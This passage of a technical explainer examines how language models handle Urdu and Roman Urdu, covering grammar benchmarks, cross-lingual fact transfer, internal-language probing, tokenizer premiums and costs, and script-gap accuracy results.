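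A single response can also be a fluke. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) avoids multiple choice and collects 20 open-ended answers per question, 10 at each of two levels of randomness. A program converts the answers into English so the researchers can compare how often each one appears in each language. All four models tested, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 4 Maverick, gave unstable answers across languages.

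### Is grammar the cause?

UrBLiMP covers ten grammatical phenomena. Adeeba and colleagues took sentences from an Urdu treebank (a collection of sentences marked with their grammatical structure) and from a web corpus of 735 million tokens, and used rules to introduce one error into each. The table shows the results for Llama 3 70B, the best of the twenty models, and for Gemma 3 27B before and after instruction tuning. Random guessing would score 50%.

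| Phenomenon | Error in the incorrect sentence | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 3 27B, pretrained | Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect | Habitual verb with a marker of completion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dative object | No *ko* after an object that needs it | 96.4% | 99.6% | 94.4% | 94.3% |
| Ergativity | Wrong verb form or agreement with a subject marked *ne* | 96.4% | 94.9% | 94.0% | 97.7% |
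| Experiencer subject | "I" instead of "to me" | 95.8% | 84.2% | 56.1% | 93.9% |
| Honorifics | Singular verb for a respected person | 98.0% | 84.3% | 85.0% | 94.2% |
| Noun and adjective | Adjective in the wrong gender | 94.0% | 97.0% | 92.5% | 97.3% |
| Oblique forms | Basic form where the sentence requires a changed one | 92.8% | 92.8% | 85.1% | 95.5% |
| Participial relatives | Wrong verb form in phrases like "the opened door" | 92.7% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 95.6% |
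| Subject and verb | Wrong number, gender or person | 87.1% | 94.9% | 92.6% | 95.7% |
| Word order | Noun moved out of its clause | 94.1% | 91.1% | 83.2% | 98.8% |
| Average | | 94.7% | 92.4% | 86.8% | 96.1% |

Llama 3 70B is within five points of native speakers on everything except subject-verb agreement, where it is more than eight points behind. Most of the errors involve gender when the verb comes long after the subject. One test sentence describes a woman teacher who, after the lesson, would sit comfortably on a chair and sleep. The verb "sleep" has to be feminine, but several words separate it from "teacher", and most of the models preferred the masculine form.

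Instruction tuning seems to lower grammar scores. Gemma 3 27B fell to 56% on experiencer subjects, barely above chance, and the smallest Gemma 3 fell from 86.7% to 71.5% on average. The drop was statistically significant for the three smaller sizes. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) found the same pattern in six model families using MultiBLiMP, which has 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages and tests only agreement. Across all the pairs, training after pretraining turned 14.5% of Gemma 4 31B's answers from right to wrong and only 2.9% from wrong to right.

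The drop in score from the pretrained model to the later version was small for Urdu, at least in Gemma 3 27B. On the 550 Urdu pairs in MultiBLiMP, the score fell from 97.3% to 96.5%, while the English score fell from 99.2% to 96.2%. The pretrained model scored about two points lower in Urdu than in English, and the later version scored about the same in both.

The two tests give different results for Llama, however. Llama 3 8B scored 76.6% on subject-verb agreement in UrBLiMP, while the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.2% on the Urdu pairs in MultiBLiMP. The tests use different sentences, and UrBLiMP may contain more in which the verb is far from its subject. They also use different scoring methods. MultiBLiMP compares the total probability of the two sentences, while UrBLiMP compares perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability per token. If a correct sentence has a log-probability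 of −40 over 20 tokens and an incorrect one has −42 over 22 tokens, the total favours the correct sentence, but the average (−2.00 against −1.91) favours the incorrect one. Scoring the same pairs both ways would show how much this matters.

Asking a model which sentence is correct is a poor substitute for comparing the probabilities it assigns to the sentences. Across the largest model of each family, Chen and Jumelet found that pretrained models averaged about 70% accuracy when asked to name the correct sentence, against 82% when the researchers compared probabilities. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.5% and 80.9%, respectively. A model can fail when asked directly because it is bad at following instructions.

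For the better models, grammar is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Llama 3.1 8B got 96.2% of the Urdu agreement pairs right but answered only 44% of UrduMMLU questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. Grammar may well be the problem for weaker models, since mT5-small, the lowest-scoring model in UrBLiMP, averaged 50.7%. A high score is still limited evidence, because choosing between two short sentences is easier than following a long question or writing a correct paragraph.

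### Facts learned in English

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested whether facts transfer from English to Persian, which has nearly the same script as Urdu. They continued pretraining a small English model (572 million parameters) on about 60 billion tokens of Persian text. They tested it in both languages on 500 facts, such as where a person died, each with one correct answer and four plausible wrong ones.

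A model that gives the right answer in Persian may simply have read it in Persian. To rule this out, the researchers trained another copy on a corpus from which they had deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject of any of the 500 facts. This removed 8.5% of the text. As a control, they trained a third copy after deleting a similar amount of unrelated text. Their percentages translate into these counts:

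| Persian training text | Right in both | Right only in English | Right only in Persian | Wrong in both | Persian accuracy if right in English | Persian accuracy if wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 200 | 54 | 170 | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Full corpus | 157 | 106 | 76 | 161 | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Subjects deleted | 103 | 155 | 59 | 183 | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Unrelated text deleted | 167 | 104 | 69 | 160 | 61.6% | 30.1% |

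The copy that never saw the subjects in Persian still knew some of the facts. It answered 39.9% of the questions correctly in Persian when it had them right in English, and 24.4% when it had them wrong. The English-only model shows hardly any such difference, so it can't be explained by some questions being easier. If guessing gets 24.4% right, correcting for it suggests that the copy could use only about a fifth of the facts it had in English when answering in Persian. The control copy did as well as the one trained on the full corpus, so the loss came from deleting the facts rather than from training on less text.

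Deleting only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer left a copy of the model that still got 30.1% right in Persian on questions it had got wrong in English, probably because the facts were spread over neighbouring sentences. A study of Urdu that removes facts this way would overestimate transfer between languages.

The choice of wrong options also matters. When the researchers drew them at random, the 39.9% rose to 49.9%. If a person has a Persian name and only one of the cities listed is in Iran, the model can pick that city without knowing where the person was born. A question about a Pakistani poet's birthplace should therefore offer several Pakistani cities.

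Transfer depended heavily on how often a fact's subject appeared in the English corpus. Facts transferred at about the level of guessing when their subjects had fewer than 1,000 mentions, and at 46% to 51% when their subjects had 100,000 to 10 million. The median number of English mentions was 196,000 for globally known subjects and 284 for subjects tied to the Persian-speaking world, although the two groups were about equally common in Persian text.

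Oji and colleagues report that 41.5% of the globally known facts transferred but only 25.0% of the Persian-related ones. The second figure rests on 24 facts, because the model got only 21.1% of the 114 Persian-related questions right in English. For most of these questions, the model had no knowledge to transfer. The same may be true of many of the questions in Urdu tests about Pakistan and Urdu literature, which would fit the drop of 25 to 40 points from science to Urdu-centred humanities that Tabassum and colleagues found in many models. A model would probably also get such a question wrong in English, which would put it in the "wrong in both" row.

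The model in this experiment was tiny by current standards. Oji and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goldman and colleagues in which larger models recalled more facts but were not much better at transferring them. That study did not remove anything from the training data, and nobody seems to have run an experiment that does so with a large model.

Some published gaps are much larger, but they come from selected questions. MBZUAI's *New method reveals major cross-lingual gaps in language models* (2025) describes a test of ten models in 16 languages. GPT-4o translated English questions, and a search program then altered them until they became hard in the other language without changing their meaning. The models' accuracy was nearly 100% in English and fell by more than 50% on average in the other languages. It fell by nearly 60% even in Chinese, which has plenty of training text. The search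 looked for questions that models get right only in English, so the results show that such questions are easy to find, at about five cents each, but not how common they are.

In the honesty test of *Pak3H* (2026), a set of benchmarks adapted to Pakistan, GPT-4o-mini fell from 70.21% in English to 50.62% in Urdu. The Urdu version changed the content as well as the language, so the drop does not separate facts the model never learned from facts it could not use in Urdu.

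### Do models work in English internally?

One explanation for facts that work only in English is that models handle other languages by way of English. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer revises a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state, and the model turns the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens, a method from 2020, applies this final step to an earlier layer:

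$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U h)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $W_U$ is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result estimates which token the model would write next if it stopped at that layer.

Wendler and colleagues used the method in 2024 on Llama 2, whose training data was 89.7% English. They asked the model to translate words between two languages other than English, and the middle layers often gave the English word before the later layers produced the word in the target language. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can you map it to English?* that the middle layers may hold concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words, so the model is not necessarily translating into English.

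Later work has found similar patterns. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Schut and colleagues and by Lindsey and colleagues, as further evidence that models use English as a default. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off models' written reasoning at different points in 11 languages to see whether the models had already reached the correct answer. The models reached it early more often in languages with plenty of training text. Internally, the answer developed in much the same way in every language, following a pattern close to the English one.

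The main objection is that the logit lens may itself favour English. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared the plain logit lens with two other methods on the same hidden states. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer before reading out the tokens. The other method ignores the vocabulary and checks which language's typical hidden states a given state most resembles. The logit lens pointed to English much more than these two did, and they mostly favoured the language of the task.

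None of the three methods is unbiased. A model's final step is fitted to the last layer and may give wrong readings of earlier ones, while the tuned lens may pull every layer towards the language of the final answer. Nobody can observe the "true" internal language, so Bayazit and colleagues can't say which method is right. They also found that English was weaker in more multilingual models, with the strongest presence in Llama 2, less in Aya 23 and the least in Apertus. The findings for Llama 2 may therefore not hold for a newer model with more Urdu in its training data.

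Changing a model's hidden states gives stronger evidence than reading them. Ravisankar and colleagues took questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but not in another language. They ran the model on both versions, copied the hidden state at one position and layer from the English run into the other run, and checked whether the answer became correct. The reading test Belebele had 148 such questions in Italian, and copying the state at layer 14 corrected 68.9% of them.

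Some of that effect could come from copying the answer letter rather than the meaning, so the researchers also copied states from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. In 41.2% of the failures, about 61 of the 148, only the matching English question fixed the answer. So for a large share of these questions, the model had what it needed in English but did not build an equally useful state from the Italian. The result doesn't show that the model normally translates Italian into English. The experiment covered only the languages that Llama 3.1 officially supports, which include Hindi but not Urdu. The model scored 55.4% on Belebele in Hindi against 80.3% in English.

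### Predicting accuracy from alignment with English

Researchers call the similarity between hidden states for the same sentence in two languages cross-lingual alignment. A common measure takes $N$ sentences and their translations and turns each sentence into a vector, $u_i$ in Urdu and $v_i$ in English. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u_i, v_i) = \frac{u_i \cdot v_i}{\lVert u_i \rVert\,\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

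A pair counts as aligned if the two translations are more similar to each other than either is to any other sentence in the opposite language. The score is the share of pairs that are aligned. The average cosine similarity would be less useful, because a model's hidden states all point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated sentences look similar.

Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, compared 27 versions of alignment scores in 44 languages, using the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 families. For each model, they measured the correlation across languages between alignment with English and accuracy. The best correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.97 for sorting texts by topic and from 0.70 to 0.97 for reading comprehension. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method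 works, because they are the best of 27 for each model and the best version differed between models. Someone who wants to predict an Urdu score can't know in advance which version to use.

A high correlation across languages also doesn't show that alignment causes accuracy, because languages with more training text probably have both better alignment and better scores. Within each language, Ravisankar and colleagues compared questions that the model got right in both that language and English with questions that it got right only in English. Alignment was higher for the first group in 30 of 33 comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight. Alignment therefore predicts how well a model will do in Urdu overall better than it predicts which Urdu questions the model will get wrong.

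Al Ali and colleagues found that, in Qwen3 14B, languages that align well with English usually align well with other languages too, so English may not be special here either. In translation, though, alignment with English predicted quality at least as well as alignment between the source and target languages did, as one would expect if models do pass through something close to English.

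## Checking how a tokenizer splits Urdu and Roman Urdu

A tokenizer is a separate program with a fixed vocabulary, and anyone who has a copy can run it on Urdu text without running the model, so it is the easiest part of the system to check. Token counts can be used to work out what using the model in Urdu will cost, but not whether the model understands Urdu. A careful check may also find letters that the tokenizer can't represent.

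### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which began in 1994 as a way to compress data. It builds a vocabulary from a training text:

1. Treat the text as a sequence of bytes, and start with the 256 possible bytes as the vocabulary.
2. Count every pair of adjacent tokens and find the most frequent pair.
3. Join that pair into a new token, add it to the vocabulary, and rewrite the text with it.
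4. Count again, and repeat until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size, typically 100,000 tokens or more.

To split a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the order in which it learned them.

*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) gives an example of merging pairs of tokens in the phrase "she shakes shoes", which has 16 characters including the spaces. The pair *s* and *h* occurs three times, more than any other, so the first new token is *sh* and the phrase shrinks to 13 tokens. The next merge joins the space to *sh*, which occurs twice, and the one after joins *e* and *s*. The phrase now has nine tokens, and no pair occurs more than once.

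English dominates the training text of most tokenizers, so most merges join English pairs. If Urdu makes up 0.03% of the text, its share of Common Crawl pages, a pair that accounts for 3% of all pairs in Urdu accounts for only about 0.0009% of pairs overall. That pair competes with whole English words for a place in the vocabulary.

The word *kya* ("what") has three letters in Urdu script, کیا. Each letter takes two bytes, so the word starts out as six tokens. The table shows how an invented vocabulary might split it. This vocabulary has a token for *ee*, learned from English, and one for the letter alif, because Arabic, Persian and Urdu all use it, but none for the other two letters.

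| Text | Bytes | Split by the invented vocabulary | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| کیا | 6 | two halves of kaf, two halves of ye, alif | 5 |
| kya | 3 | k, y, a | 3 |
| keeya | 5 | k, ee, y, a | 4 |

With more Urdu in the training text, the tokenizer would first merge the bytes of each letter, leaving three tokens, then merge kaf with ye, leaving two, and finally merge the whole word into one. A large recent vocabulary probably does contain a word as common as *kya*, so the long sequences come mostly from rarer words.

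Roman spellings have an advantage because each Latin letter is a single byte, but they are inconsistent. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (2025) notes that the lack of a standard spelling increases the number of distinct words in Roman Urdu. A word's occurrences are split among its spellings, so perhaps none of them is frequent enough to get its own token.

Urdu script has a smaller version of this problem. *A Corpus-Driven SentencePiece Unigram Tokenizer for Sindhi* (2026) reports that web text in Sindhi, which uses an extended form of the same script, mixes different codes for letters that look alike. The letter *he* can appear as U+0647 (Arabic) or U+06C1 (Urdu), which give the tokenizer different bytes. Standard Unicode normalization doesn't unify these two codes, so it is worth counting both in a sample of Urdu text before tokenizing it.

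### Tokens per word and the tokenization premium

Tokens per word is the number of tokens in a text divided by the number of words, so a tokenizer that turns 1,000 Urdu words into 2,300 tokens averages 2.3. Most papers count any text between two spaces as a word. This works for English but less well for Urdu, because writers of Perso-Arabic scripts often leave out the space between words, or put one inside a word to keep a letter in the right shape. In *A Scalable Framework for Automated NER Annotation Correction in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), correcting the spaces in one sentence reduced it from 21 tokens to 17. Such corrections also change the number of words, so tokens per word can rise or fall even if the tokenizer stays the same.

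The tokenization premium avoids counting words. It compares the tokens in Urdu sentences with the tokens in their English translations:

$$P = \frac{\sum_i T(x_i^{\text{Urdu}})}{\sum_i T(x_i^{\text{English}})}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $x_i$ is sentence $i$ in each language. Churchill and Skiena instead compute the ratio for each sentence and average the ratios, which gives short sentences more weight. Suppose two English sentences have 10 and 40 tokens and their Urdu translations have 30 and 60. The ratio of the totals is 90/50, or 1.8, but the average of the two ratios (3 and 1.5) is 2.25. On real text the two methods give nearly the same result. For GPT-4's tokenizer, the ratio of the totals is 4.36 and the average ratio is 4.43, and for GPT-4o's they are 1.66 and 1.68.

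A premium also depends on how well the tokenizer handles English. Burkert and colleagues found that the tokenizer of Claude 4.7 and 4.8 fits 3.1 characters of English into a token, against 4.2 to 4.8 for other tokenizers. A 1,000-character English text therefore takes about 320 tokens with Claude and about 220 elsewhere. If the premium for some language were 1.5 with Claude and 2 elsewhere, the same text in that language would take about 480 tokens with Claude and 440 elsewhere, so Claude's tokenizer would use more tokens despite its lower premium. It is therefore better to report token counts alongside the premium.

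### Urdu on nine tokenizers

In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) counted tokens for 25 combinations of language and script in India, including Urdu. They used the 2,009 sentences of FLORES-200, which are professionally translated and written in a formal, Wikipedia-like style. Four of their nine tokenizers come from Sarvam AI, an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages. The table has seven rows because Sarvam-M gave the same counts as Mistral-Nemo, whose tokenizer it builds on, and Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B share a tokenizer. The last column multiplies the premium by the average number of tokens per English sentence on the same tokenizer.

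| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | Urdu premium | Hindi premium | Tokens in an average Urdu sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (cl100k_base) | 100,277 | 4.36 | 4.78 | 115 |
| Qwen2.5 | 151,665 | 3.16 | 4.43 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128,815 | 2.37 | 2.81 | 62 |
| Mistral-Nemo, Sarvam-M | 131,072 | 1.76 | 1.79 | 48 |
| GPT-4o (o200k_base) | 200,019 | 1.66 | 1.57 | 43 |
| Sarvam-30B, Sarvam-105B | 262,144 | 1.53 | 1.31 | 40 |
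| Sarvam-1 | 68,096 | 7.41 | 1.14 | 226 |

The same Urdu sentence takes 40 tokens on one tokenizer and 226 on another. Relative to English, Sarvam-1 needs the fewest tokens of any tokenizer for Hindi and the most for Urdu, even though the two languages are closely related. It also needs about seven times as many tokens as English for Sindhi and Kashmiri in Arabic script, so a tokenizer "for Indian languages" may not cover Urdu's alphabet. Vocabulary size is also a poor guide to the token count. Qwen2.5 has a larger vocabulary than Mistral-Nemo but needs nearly twice as many tokens for Urdu.

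Some of these results also apply to newer models. OpenAI's software library assigns o200k_base to both GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Arimbur and colleagues confirmed that DeepSeek's V4 models split plain text exactly as V3 does. Claude and Gemini are not in the table because Anthropic and Google don't publish their tokenizers. Burkert and colleagues compared tokenizer families across many languages and found that Google's had the lowest premiums, at most 3.4 for any script.

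Many older tokenizers did badly on Urdu. Churchill and Skiena report an Urdu premium of 6.33 for GPT-2, 5.41 for Claude 2.1, 4.40 for Mistral 7B and 3.13 for Llama 3. Two models built for many languages did much better, with 1.72 for Google's multilingual BERT and 1.31 for Meta's M2M-100. Google's T5, from 2019, also has a low premium, 1.92, but that figure is suspicious because its training text was English, German, French and Romanian. Its premium for simplified Chinese is 0.29, which would mean that Chinese needs less than a third as many tokens as English. Churchill and Skiena suggest that T5's vocabulary included many Chinese characters from the start, but their own breakdown of that vocabulary lists only ten three-byte characters, the kind Chinese uses.

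The count is more likely low because T5 replaces each run of unknown letters with a single placeholder, which discards the text. Turning the tokens back into text and comparing the result with the original shows whether this has happened. If a tokenizer fails this check on Urdu, its premium for Urdu is not meaningful.

### The same text in both scripts

Arimbur and colleagues also compared native and romanized versions of the same text. They used Dakshina, a collection of Wikipedia strings in 12 South Asian languages, including 9,759 Urdu strings, that native speakers rewrote in Latin letters. A ratio below 1 in the table means that the romanized version needs fewer tokens. The last column multiplies the Urdu ratio by the Urdu premium to estimate the premium for Roman Urdu. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different texts.

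| Tokenizer | Romanized ÷ native, Urdu | Romanized ÷ native, range over 12 languages | Estimated Roman Urdu premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (cl100k_base) | 0.48 | 0.25 to 0.53 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 to 0.75 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.88 | 0.45 to 0.88 | 2.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.11 | 0.17 to 1.11 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o (o200k_base) | 1.10 | 0.70 to 1.10 | 1.8 |
| Sarvam-30B, Sarvam-105B | 1.16 | 0.15 to 1.37 | 1.8 |
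| Sarvam-1 | 0.30 | 0.20 to 1.86 | 2.2 |

Typing Urdu in Latin letters halves the number of tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer but adds 10% with GPT-4o's. With Sarvam-30B's tokenizer, romanized text takes more tokens than native script for every Indian language in the set except Sindhi. With Sarvam-1's, it takes 1.55 to 1.86 times as many in the nine Indian languages with Devanagari-type scripts, but 0.30 times as many in Urdu. The very low ratios of romanized to native-script tokens, 0.15 to 0.20, are for Sinhala, whose script the Mistral and Sarvam tokenizers cover badly.

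The last column explains most of the reversal. The estimated premium for Roman Urdu stays near 2 on all seven tokenizers, while the premium for Urdu script ranges from 1.5 to 7.4. Urdu script now needs fewer tokens where the tokenizer learned from enough text in that script, but still needs many where it learned from little.

The strongest support for this explanation comes from Ukrainian. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter*, used GPT-4o's tokenizer to compare Cyrillic and Latin versions of 8.37 million word forms in five languages. Cyrillic needed fewer tokens for Ukrainian and Kazakh, and Latin needed fewer for Serbian, Moldovan and Azerbaijani. In each language, the script that needed fewer tokens was the one that dominates the web. The comparison covers only five languages, and Dobrovolskyi judged which script dominates rather than measuring it. A second experiment tests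 the cause more directly. Dobrovolskyi trained new tokenizers on equal amounts of English and Ukrainian. With these, Ukrainian used 1.30 times as many tokens per word as English, compared with 2.22 times for GPT-4o's tokenizer on the same words.

Part of that improvement came from splitting English into more tokens. Ukrainian fell about 26%, from 2.78 tokens per word to 2.05, while English rose about 26%, from 1.26 to 1.58. Equal shares for Urdu and English would probably involve a similar trade-off. Cyrillic and Urdu letters both take two bytes, but this does not set a lower limit on token counts, since a tokenizer trained only on Ukrainian used fewer tokens for Ukrainian than for English.

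The romanization system also affects the token count. Dobrovolskyi found that on GPT-4o's tokenizer, Ukrainian text romanized with the spelling used in passports took 2.4% more tokens than Cyrillic, while a system with accented letters took 10.8% more. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) report in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* that romanized text in eight Indian languages takes 1.84 times as many tokens as native script on their tokenizer. They converted the text with ITRANS, a formal transliteration scheme that few people would use in text messages.

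Casual Roman Urdu could well take fewer tokens than any of these figures suggest, because people mix English words into it. The nearest measurement is for Hinglish, which is Hindi in Latin letters mixed with English. Across 13,732 social media posts, Arimbur and colleagues found that Hinglish took 1.28 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 1.36 times as many with GPT-4's. A good test of Roman Urdu would use real messages with English translations rather than transliterated Wikipedia text.

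### Price, context and speed

Companies that sell access to models charge per token, usually more for output than for input. Arimbur and colleagues estimate the bill for a customer-support bot that handles 100,000 chats a month, each with 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens in English. At GPT-4o's prices of \$2.50 per million input tokens and \$10 per million output tokens, the English bill is

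$$100{,}000 \times \left(800 \times \frac{2.50}{10^6} + 400 \times \frac{10}{10^6}\right) = \$600$$

and the Urdu bill is 1.66 times as much, or about \$996. With DeepSeek's cheaper model, the bill goes from about \$72 to \$171. The Urdu bill there is still less than a third of the English bill on GPT-4o, so the choice of model matters more than the premium. The estimate assumes that the whole conversation is in Urdu. Many bots also send a long set of English instructions with every request, and the premium does not apply to those.

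The premium also reduces how much text fits in a model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) calculates the window's effective size by dividing it by the premium. A 128,000-token window filled with Urdu holds as much text as 77,000 tokens of English on GPT-4o's tokenizer, and as much as 29,000 on GPT-4's. For a student asking questions about a long Urdu document, this may matter more than the price.

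Models write one token at a time, so a longer sequence also takes longer to produce. The premium measured on translated sentences is a first estimate of the delay, because answer length also varies by language. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a reasoning test in 43 languages, Claude needed 2.71 times as many input tokens for Thai as for English, but 2.01 times as many output tokens. For some other languages the models wrote much longer reasoning about the same questions.

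Energy use also depends mainly on the output. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports that generating tokens takes most of a language model's time and energy. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, running on one Nvidia B200 chip, used 95 joules for an average chat response and 2,192 joules for a response to a problem that needed reasoning. The reasoning responses were longer and took about twice as much energy per token. These measurements compare tasks, not languages, so any figure for Urdu is an estimate. If the energy per token stayed constant, a 95-joule English response would take about 300 joules in Urdu, based on the ratio of Urdu to English tokens in Qwen2.5's tokenizer. Longer responses may also use more energy per token, which would make the true figure higher.

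Shortening the input is one way to reduce the token count without changing the tokenizer. Dobrovolskyi used a small model to delete less informative words from Ukrainian product descriptions, which cut the input by 47% to 49%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered the same 74 of 80 questions correctly with the shortened and the full text. The questions asked for prices, ratings and brand names, which remain usable after other words are deleted, but an Urdu essay might lose more of its meaning.

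### Token counts and accuracy

Languages that need more tokens per word tend to have lower scores. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared tokens per word with accuracy for ten models in five subjects, and accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 comparisons. The trend was statistically significant in 24 of them, and in 12 after correcting for the number of tests. In those 12, accuracy was 8 to 18.5 points lower for each additional token per word. The 50 comparisons are weaker evidence than 50 independent ones would be, because they reuse the same languages and a language that is hard for one model is probably hard for the others too.

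The larger problem is that when a language has little training text, the tokenizer learns few merges for it and the model gets little practice with it in pretraining. Both would lower its scores, and a comparison across languages can't separate the two effects. *mmPISA-bench* found the same association for Claude and GPT, and has the same weakness.

Comparing several tokenizers within one language removes most of this problem. *TokEval* (2026) does this for 31 languages and measures loss in bits per byte of text instead of per token, so the unit doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Within a language, an increase of one standard deviation in tokens per word went with slightly worse prediction, by 0.018 bits per byte. Raj and colleagues lowered their model's loss on Indian languages from 0.85 to 0.62 bits per byte with continued pretraining. The texts differ, so the comparison is loose, but it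 suggests that better training data would help much more than a better tokenizer.

There are also capable models whose tokenizers split Urdu into many tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 both scored 97.4% on the science and maths questions in UrduMMLU, although GPT-5.4 needs about 30% fewer tokens for the same Urdu if it splits text as GPT-5 does. Scores that high leave little room for a difference to appear, but they rule out a large penalty from a token premium of 2.4, at least on school questions.

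Latin letters don't guarantee few tokens or accurate answers. In Roy and colleagues' test of GPT-4o's tokenizer, Yoruba, a West African language that marks its tones with accents, has a premium of 2.37, higher than Hindi, Bengali, Arabic or Tamil. Mizo, from north-east India, has a premium between 1.8 and 2.1 on every tokenizer that Arimbur and colleagues tested. In *The Token Tax*, African languages, most of which use Latin letters, trailed English by an average of 30 points. Models may also do worse in Roman Urdu than in English, but comparing their accuracy in the two Urdu scripts requires asking the same questions in both.

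Where the tokenizer cuts a word might matter as well as how often. A cut between a stem and its ending, unlike one in an arbitrary place, leaves pieces that have the same meaning in other words. Arimbur and colleagues checked this for Hindi, the closest language to Urdu in their data, using 59,676 words that other researchers had already divided into meaningful parts. Only 34% of the cuts that Sarvam-30B's tokenizer made inside words fell on a boundary between those parts, and only 20% of GPT-4o's did. Cutting after every letter would give 14%. Nobody has yet shown how much misplaced cuts reduce a model's accuracy.

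### Adding tokens to a finished model

A model learns what its tokens mean during pretraining, so replacing the tokenizer afterwards would make most of its weights useless. Adding tokens is less drastic, but it is difficult to find a suitable embedding for a token that the model has never seen. An embedding is the list of numbers that the model reads in place of a token.

Churchill and Skiena tried this on Llama 3.2 1B without any training. They gave a single new token to each character that the tokenizer had split into several byte tokens. The simplest method sets the new embedding to the average of the embeddings it replaces. They ran the model on the same sentences with the old and the new tokens, averaged the last hidden states in each case, and measured the cosine similarity between the two averages. A similarity of 1 would mean that the new tokens did not change the direction of the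 average.

Averaging gave a similarity of 0.82 for Urdu, where 78% of the tokens in the new version were additions, and a mean of 0.81 over 12 languages. Copying the embedding of the single most similar existing token did a little better for Urdu, at 0.85, but much worse for most other languages. A similarity of 0.82 is hard to interpret because even unrelated sentences can score high, and Churchill and Skiena did not test whether the model still answered questions correctly. The shortened Urdu clearly changes what the model computes, and this score alone is not enough to justify using it.

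The change also creates a problem for output, because the model can then write a letter with either the new token or the old bytes. It divides the letter's probability between the two, so it may choose a different letter. Churchill and Skiena suggest using the new tokens only for input, which would reduce the number of tokens needed to read Urdu but not to write it.

Raj and colleagues added 32,000 tokens to Nemotron 3 Nano, an open model from Nvidia, and then trained it further. They created the new tokens by continuing byte-pair encoding on text in eight Indian languages. Tokens per word fell by 38.6%, from 3.55 to 2.18. As in the Llama experiment, each new embedding started as the average of the ones it replaced. Starting the embeddings this way still lowered the model's score on HellaSwag, an English test of everyday reasoning, from 79.0% to 71.5%.

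They then trained only the new embeddings, on about 3 billion tokens. On the first attempt, the HellaSwag score fell to 34.0% because a setting in the training software slowly shrank the old embeddings, which were supposed to stay fixed. An attempt with only Indian-language text reached 50.0%. When they made a tenth of the text English, the score returned to 79.0%. The likely reason is that the model chooses each token from the old and new ones together, so it needs English in training to learn when not to choose the new ones.

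Raj and colleagues also found that one new token, a faulty combination of a space and a line break, appeared in many English texts and distorted them. Anyone who adds Urdu tokens should list the most frequent tokens in ordinary English text before and after the change. None of the eight languages uses Arabic script, so Urdu would need its own merges. Roman Urdu probably would too, because their tokenizer still needs 1.66 times as many tokens for romanized Hindi as for Hindi in Devanagari, even though they included romanized text when they built the new vocabulary.

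## Testing whether Roman Urdu is harder than Urdu script

Token counts don't show which script a model handles better. A direct comparison asks a model the same questions in both scripts and measures the script gap:

$$\text{script gap} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{Urdu script}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{Roman Urdu}}$$

A positive script gap means that Roman Urdu is harder than Urdu script. Published results conflict. In one study, most models answered medical questions slightly better in Roman Urdu, but in another, models translated Urdu idioms better from Urdu script. Romanized health messages in Indian languages were also harder for models than messages in the native scripts. These studies used very different romanized text, which probably explains much of the conflict.

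### Medical questions

*U-MIRAGE* (Faheem, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 7,663 multiple-choice medical questions in English, Urdu script and Roman Urdu. The questions come from five English tests, with more than half from MedMCQA. The table shows accuracy when the models answered directly. The last column gives the script gap for a second prompt, which told the models to think step by step but return only the answer's letter.

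| Model | English | Urdu script | Roman Urdu | Script gap | Script gap, step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 80.77% | 73.00% | 74.61% | −1.61 | −4.76 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 71.78% | 68.09% | 65.83% | +2.26 | −3.98 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.55% | 33.66% | 34.53% | −0.87 | −5.86 |
| Gemma 2 2B, quantized | 42.03% | 31.24% | 32.46% | −1.22 | −0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, quantized | 25.92% | 23.04% | 23.78% | −0.74 | −1.14 |
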